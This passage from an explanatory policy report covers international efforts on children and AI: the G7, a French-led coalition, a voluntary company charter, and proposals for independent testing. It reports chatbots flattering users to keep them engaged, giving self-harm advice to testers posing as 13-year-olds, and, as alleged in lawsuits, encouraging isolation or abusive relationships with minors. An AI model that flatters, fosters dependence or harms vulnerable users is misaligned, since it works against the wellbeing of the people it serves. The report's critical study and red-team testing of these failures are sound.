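| What the G7 asked for | A possible measure | Starting point or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and removal of criminal sexual images | Time from posting to removal | X left 29 of 101 sampled images of children online for at least a week |
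| Effective age checks | Share of children below a network's minimum age who have an account | 67% of French children aged 8 to 10 say they have one |
| Protective default settings | Share of minors' accounts that still have them switched on | Companies hold the data |
| Feeds that reduce exposure to risks | What test accounts registered to 13-year-olds are shown | Results vary with each account's behaviour |
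| Safer chatbots | Replies to a fixed set of messages from a simulated child | The G7 has not defined a safe reply |

Several of these measures would be cheap. A regulator could also repeat Reuters' test of Grok every few months. The measures on default settings would require companies to cooperate.

Even good figures would not show that the G7 had caused an improvement. The American 48-hour removal rule and the EU ban on nudification tools both took effect in 2026, and ministers could list them as progress even though they came from domestic and EU lawmaking. A more honest assessment would separate what members had already planned from what they did because of the G7, and name the companies that had changed their products.

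The G7 has a model for public reporting in the Hiroshima AI Process, the programme on advanced AI it began under Japan's presidency in 2023. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they apply the G7's code of conduct, and the OECD publishes the answers. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round in April 2025 and 31 in the second, published in October 2026. The same method could show which companies test image generators for child abuse material or limit romantic role-play with minors. However, companies report on themselves and take part voluntarily, so those with the worst records can stay away.

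### The American presidency in 2027

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities have agreed to continue exchanging information on age checks, and in their June communiqué they look forward to meeting again "under the presidency of the United States in 2027". The exchange is in line with US policy. In February 2026, the FTC issued a policy statement to encourage the use of age verification to protect children online, and the authorities list it among the guidance they take note of.

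The change of chair poses a greater risk to the scientific platform. If the talks on its launch run past December, the United States will decide how much time the G7 gives them. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, but a research body would impose no duties on American companies, and the administration has treated child safety as an exception before. It might object more strongly if the platform asked those companies for data.

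France could reduce the risk by placing the platform at the OECD, which has a permanent staff and took part in both the June roundtable and the October meeting. The work could then continue even if the United States chose other priorities for its G7 presidency, though it would still need funding, and the companies whose services it studied would still have to cooperate.

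## Why did France turn to a wider coalition, and what have AI companies signed?

Three weeks after the Evian summit, France, Spain and Kenya launched a coalition on children's rights and AI. Its 18 founding states do not include the United States, Britain or Germany. The most visible result so far is a voluntary charter of 10 November, in which AI companies promise to support independent research on how their products affect children. OpenAI has signed it. Under the charter, companies still test their own products before release "where relevant", and no one gains the power to fine them. Most of this work concerns chatbots rather than sexual images.

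### What do chatbots do to children?

With a chatbot, unlike a nudification tool, the child is the user, and the damage may build up over months of private conversation. Researchers and parents worry mainly about emotional dependence, in which a child comes to rely on the chatbot for comfort and company and turns less to other people, and about what the chatbot tells a child who is thinking about self-harm or suicide.

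Chatbot use is already common among teenagers. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025, 64% said they used chatbots and about three in ten said they did so every day. An expert report that Macron received in November 2026 gives a similar figure for daily use of generative AI, one in four 12- to 17-year-olds. The report adds that nearly half of young people in France talk to AI about personal matters, according to Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026), an article in an AI-written newspaper.

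Far fewer teenagers seem to use chatbots for emotional support. Pew put the share at 12% of American teenagers in a February 2026 report. A survey published the previous summer by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found that 72% had used an AI companion, but it counted anyone who had tried one even once, so it is weak evidence of dependence.

In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran the best experiment on chatbot dependence, following 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how long to spend, so lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more. Nobody has run a comparable trial on 13-year-olds, who might react differently.

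The evidence on why people come back is better. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user had behaved badly. In their experiments, people also preferred the flattering answers and were more willing to use such a model again. This gives companies a commercial reason to keep their chatbots agreeable. A psychiatrist made the point more bluntly in an AFP story published by Blick, *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* ("AI flatters you to make money from your brain, according to a psychiatrist", 2026).

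The most quoted test on self-harm comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also estimated the number of Grok's images. In August 2025 its researchers posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and obtained advice on self-harm within two minutes and a suicide plan after 65 minutes. They also sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for developers and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. They chose the prompts to provoke failures, so the 53% does not measure how often real children receive harmful replies, and OpenAI has since replaced the model. But even if it happens rarely, a product fails when it tells a user who says she is 13 how to hurt herself.

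In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The figure covers all ages, and it doesn't show that the chatbot caused or worsened anyone's distress. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have had nobody else to tell.

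Not every personal conversation with a chatbot is dangerous. The report to Macron also describes benefits for isolated people and for pupils with disabilities. A shy teenager can rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot before having it with a parent.

Two deaths have shaped the debate. One was that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his mother and gave him practical help with his plans. They also allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened.

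OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that Adam should not have used the service without his parents' consent and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. No court has ruled on the family's claims. But on the day they sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. That is a serious flaw, because a child who depends on a chatbot is likely to have long conversations with it.

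Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in 2024 after long exchanges with an invented personality on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother alleged that the character had drawn him into an abusive emotional and sexual relationship. Character.AI and Google settled her case and several others in January 2026. The settlements do not establish that the companies were liable. Character.AI had already announced that it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s, which was a bigger product change than anything the G7 asked for.

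### An official report, and some inflated numbers

The report to Macron came from a commission that Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, had requested in February. The commission worked under CIANum, a council that advises the French government on AI and digital technology. Its nine experts included psychiatrists, lawyers and Marc Faddoul, a co-founder of AI Forensics, which had studied Grok's images in January. According to Le Fil IA's AI-written summary, *Nos vulnérabilités face à l’IA générative* (2026), they identified three main dangers in generative AI: people may stop exercising skills they hand over to a machine, they may become emotionally dependent on it, and others may use it to abuse them.

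The commission also looked at toys with built-in chatbots. According to Le Courrier de France, some of these toys told a non-profit's testers where to find knives and talked about sex. Parents may not realise that a talking bear contains the same kind of AI as ChatGPT.

Some statistics circulated with the report are much weaker than they sound. The Élysée's website suggested that using chatbots would reduce mental faculties by about 55%. Le Courrier de France traced the figure to a study of 54 adults in Boston who wrote essays for 20 minutes while wearing electrodes. The 55% is the largest difference in signal flow between brain regions that the researchers found between two of their three groups. It doesn't measure intelligence or memory, and no children took part. The researchers reject the word "damage".

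Another claim, that 92% of adolescents spend too much time on AI tools, comes from a survey of 764 young users that counted anyone who overused at least one of four kinds of tool. The figure for chatbots like ChatGPT was 45%. A third claim, that 10.6% of French pupils are dependent on AI, is based on about 11 of the 107 young people an association questioned. Even if those 107 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

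The exaggeration hurts the cause, because companies will find it easier to dismiss the whole subject if officials get such numbers wrong. It is also unnecessary, since the case for protecting children from a chatbot that gives advice on suicide doesn't depend on brain scans of adults in Boston.

### From a Paris forum to a UN coalition

French work on children and AI began outside the G7. The Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference that Macron created, is one of the two organisations behind iRAISE, which published the young people's manifesto and the research review around the time of the Evian summit. The forum is an association funded by companies, foundations and states, and does not answer directly to the French presidency, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Macron sitúa la protección de menores ante la IA* (2026). That allows it to bring companies and campaigners together, though companies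 also help to fund those discussions.

The next step gave governments a larger role. On 7 July, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, France, Spain and Kenya launched the Children's AI Coalition, whose full name is the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. France Diplomatie's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) lists 18 states:

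- ten EU members: Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and Spain
- eight others: Brazil, Canada, El Salvador, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, Morocco and South Korea

Four G7 members are on the list. Of the five partner countries that supported the Leaders' Call in June, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea joined at the start, but Egypt and India did not. Indonesia was one of the first countries to block Grok in January.

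UNICEF's count is slightly different. *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports support from 17 states and the European Union, including Sweden, which France did not list. Sweden's representative spoke in favour of the coalition at the launch, so the country may have backed it without formally joining.

The French Foreign Ministry presented the coalition as a continuation of its work in the G7 and did not say that it was trying to get around Washington. But reluctant governments don't have to join a voluntary coalition, so they can't weaken its texts as they could in a group that needs everyone's consent. The coalition can also continue after the United States takes over the G7 presidency in January and after Macron leaves office in May 2027.

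The drawback is that the coalition begins without the United States, and so has little influence over the one government that could regulate OpenAI, Google, Meta, Character.AI and SpaceXAI in their home country. Ten of the founding states already belong to the EU, which has binding rules for platforms and AI. The coalition could make more difference in countries such as Kenya, El Salvador or Morocco, whose regulators have far less influence over these companies than the EU does.

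Through UN agencies, the coalition has staff and worldwide reach that a G7 presidency lacks. Kaan Cetinturk, UNICEF's digital director, told the meeting that "a generation is growing up inside a global experiment". He promised that UNICEF would help governments compare what works and turn national efforts into common standards. The day before, António Guterres had called for an "AI Child Safety Pledge", which is to become part of the coalition's work.

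The members set modest aims in July: to make AI systems safe and respectful of children's rights, coordinate more closely, share evidence and listen to children. They committed to developing practical guidance but not to passing any law.

### The roadmap and the ten measures

On 22 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York, the coalition presented a roadmap backed by 26 states and eight UN entities, according to the Élysée's *Lancement de la feuille de route de la coalition* (2026). Australia had by then become a co-chair alongside France, Spain and Kenya. It has enforced an age limit on social media for nearly a year and can tell the others what went wrong.

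The coalition's growth from 18 states to 26 in eleven weeks is respectable, but the number of supporters is a poor measure of success because a government can support a roadmap without changing anything at home. A better measure would be how many of the 26 require chatbot companies to have a procedure for suicidal users, or have tested a popular chatbot with a simulated child. The members have agreed to carry their work into the next UN dialogue on AI, in 2027, which would be a good time to publish this comparison.

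Campaigners had asked for much more. Before the Geneva meeting, the 5Rights Foundation organised a joint statement that more than 120 organisations and experts eventually supported, according to its *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026). The supporters argued that commercial incentives too often take precedence over children's interests. The risks they named included companies collecting children's voices and images to train AI, and engagement-maximising systems that exploit children's immaturity.

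The signatories proposed ten measures. One is precertification, the 5Rights demand for proof of safety before sale. According to 5Rights Foundation, others include real penalties for companies that contribute to violations of children's rights, a ban on manipulative design that encourages dependency, and an end to the commercial exploitation of children, including the misuse of their images, voices and biometric data. Save the Children, which supported the statement, demanded that respecting children's rights become "a condition of doing business".

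The coalition's July aims overlap with these measures in subject but are weaker. Its members want to share evidence about risky products, whereas the campaigners want to keep such products off the market until the company has proved them safe. 5Rights still welcomed the launch in *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit* and presented it as a result of its campaign. France credited its G7 presidency. France's account seems closer to the truth, because governments rarely set up an 18-state coalition within days of receiving an open letter, but years of campaigning by groups like 5Rights had made the subject hard to ignore.

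In the autumn, UNICEF also pressed for independent testing, joining partners at the General Assembly to promote a worldwide system for evaluating AI that puts children first (*Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation*, 2026). By November, the debate was therefore more about who should test AI for its effects on children, and what should follow from the results, than about whether to test it.

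### Macron's call for a ban, and the charter of 10 November

The day before the Paris Peace Forum opened, Macron told the newspaper Les Echos that where "certain uses of AI" put children at risk, "it must be banned". Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be a "Far West". He was particularly concerned about children's mental health and their brains.

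Taken literally, this would ban almost everything, since any technology carries some risk for some children. Macron presumably meant serious risks from particular uses, such as companion chatbots for young children, but he did not say how serious a risk would have to be or who would decide.

On 9 November he went further on one point, announcing that AI companies would accept "the principle of a pre-audit and a pre-certification" of models before children could use them. This was close to what the campaigners had demanded in July. Three days earlier, an Élysée official had told reporters that France did not want children to have AI that nobody had evaluated or tested.

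The Children's AI Charter appeared the next evening. It contains no ban, which a voluntary charter could not have imposed, and no certificate. Le Courrier de France compared the text with Macron's announcement and found that it never uses the word "certification" and that companies carry out the tests before release themselves, "where relevant". The companies can therefore decide whether a test is needed, choose the method and judge the result.

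The charter focuses on research. Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) consists of a preamble, common principles, a commitment to independent research and two annexes, one on organising the research programme and one on evaluation methods and the publication of results. French officials said beforehand that companies would contribute money and technical help to develop evaluation methods, give access to data and support independent researchers. The research is meant to measure effects on children's mental health, cognitive development and behaviour, and France wants the results to inform French and European laws.

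The rules on publication are the strongest part. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish their findings even when these are negative or inconclusive. A company would prefer that a study finding harm go unpublished, while journals and newspapers tend to lose interest in a study that finds none. If only the striking results are published, parents and lawmakers get a distorted picture.

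OpenAI has confirmed that it signed and has promised $2 million to the coalition's scientific research network. The money will pay for shared tools to measure the risks and benefits of AI for children. It could fund several useful studies, but it is a small sum for OpenAI, which earned about as much every 80 minutes in 2025. The research network also resembles the scientific platform that France proposed to the G7 in October, and building both would make little sense.

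Anthropic was due to commit to the charter the same day, according to *Chatbots, jouets connectés* (Loupia, 2026). Its signature would affect children less directly because it restricts its own chatbot, Claude, to adults, although other companies can build products for minors on its models. The officials who briefed reporters said several companies would sign but named only these two.

SpaceXAI, which owns X and makes Grok, was not among the companies they named, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention it either. This doesn't prove that the company refused to sign, but nobody has publicly reported that it signed. If it has not, that would be a serious gap for chatbots as well as images. In July 2025 the company gave Grok a flirtatious anime-style companion called Ani, the kind of product that worries researchers who study emotional dependence.

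xAI does sign voluntary commitments when the White House organises them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI in a four-point plan for AI safety with independent audits and internal controls. The commitments are "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce them.

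States were to endorse a declaration called "Children First" at the forum's first summit on childhood. The declaration is separate from the companies' charter and covers health, education and nutrition as well as child protection. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates among dozens of countries that signed a declaration that week, probably this one.

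The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, is a separate text on advanced AI in general. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA objected that it is too weak.

### Three answers to who should test

On the day the Élysée published the charter, Macron received a much tougher proposal from his own experts, the CIANum commission. Its 177-page report made 18 recommendations. The most ambitious would allow consumer AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini to enter or stay on the market only after experts from several disciplines had evaluated their effects, as regulators do with medicines. Professional tools would be exempt, according to Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir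 passer un examen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a story by the French technology site 01net.

| | Who would have to show that a product is safe | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' ten measures, July | The company, before it sells the product | No sale; penalties for violations of children's rights |
| CIANum commission, 10 November | Experts from several disciplines, before and after release | The product cannot enter or stay on the market |
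| Children's AI Charter, 10 November | The company, "where relevant" | No legal penalty; independent researchers publish their findings |

The comparison with medicines has limits, because a pill stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may update a chatbot every few weeks. If each update needed a new licence, companies would postpone updates, including those that improve safety. A workable system would probably require a full evaluation for major releases and a shorter, standard set of tests for updates.

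France also could not easily introduce such a licence alone. The EU's AI Act already sets common rules for placing AI systems on the European market, so a French licence would face much the same problem as French age checks for social networks. The EU Kids Act, which the Commission proposed in September, is a more promising place for such a rule. OpenAI says it wants to take part in discussions on that law.

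### What could independent testing reveal?

Some failures are easy to find. Testers can open accounts as simulated 13-year-olds, send the same messages to several chatbots and compare the replies. They can check whether a chatbot refuses sexual role-play, whether it tells a suicidal child where to get help, and whether it still does so after 200 messages. This last check is essential, given what OpenAI has admitted about long conversations, because a chatbot that does well in a short test could still fail the children who use it most.

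Testers need many more conversations to detect rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one of every 1,000 conversations with a distressed child. A tester who ran 55 conversations, the number of requests in Reuters' first test of Grok, would have only about a 5% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 3,000 conversations. Software can conduct and sort that many, but people would still have to read the doubtful ones and agree on what counts as dangerous.

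Emotional dependence is much harder to test, because it doesn't show in any single reply. Researchers would have to follow real children for months, with their own and their parents' consent, and ask about sleep, friendships and mood as well as chatbot use. A company could make such a study far more informative by changing one feature for a random half of the volunteers, such as by making the chatbot less flattering or having it suggest a break after an hour. If the two halves differed, the feature would be the likely cause. Companies routinely run experiments like this to see what keeps people using a product.

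Outsiders can run the first kind of test without permission, as journalists and campaigners have shown. They need the companies' cooperation for long-term studies, and the charter could be valuable here if signatories do open their data. But a company that controls access to data can shape the research by deciding which questions researchers can ask, even if it doesn't interfere with the conclusions. Michael Wagner, a communication scholar who observed Meta's project with outside academics on the 2020 American election, called that arrangement "independence by permission". The CIANum commission wants the law to give authorities and accredited researchers access to data on how companies train their models, how people use them and how they make money.

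### What happens if a company fails?

The charter's main sanction is publicity. Parents and schools choosing between chatbots would pay attention to a credible test showing that one of them encourages self-harm, and so would regulators and lawyers. But publicity works best on companies that care about their reputation with families. After the outcry over Grok in January, its makers still let it produce sexualised images outside the public account.

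A voluntary promise can also acquire some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, including by breaking its own public promises. Under EU consumer law, a company can be found to have misled consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in that code. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect consumers' choices. A promise to test "where relevant" would be very hard to enforce in court.

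By contrast, a California law has, since January 2026, required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, operators must also give a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and take measures against sexually explicit images. The law is narrow, and the reminders will not cure dependence on a chatbot. But its requirements are clear, and people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

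The charter can still help lawmakers write rules like these. They have had to guess which protections work because the evidence on children is thin, and well-designed research could show them which features to restrict. That will take years, and meanwhile a signatory can release a new chatbot to teenagers after whatever testing it considers relevant.
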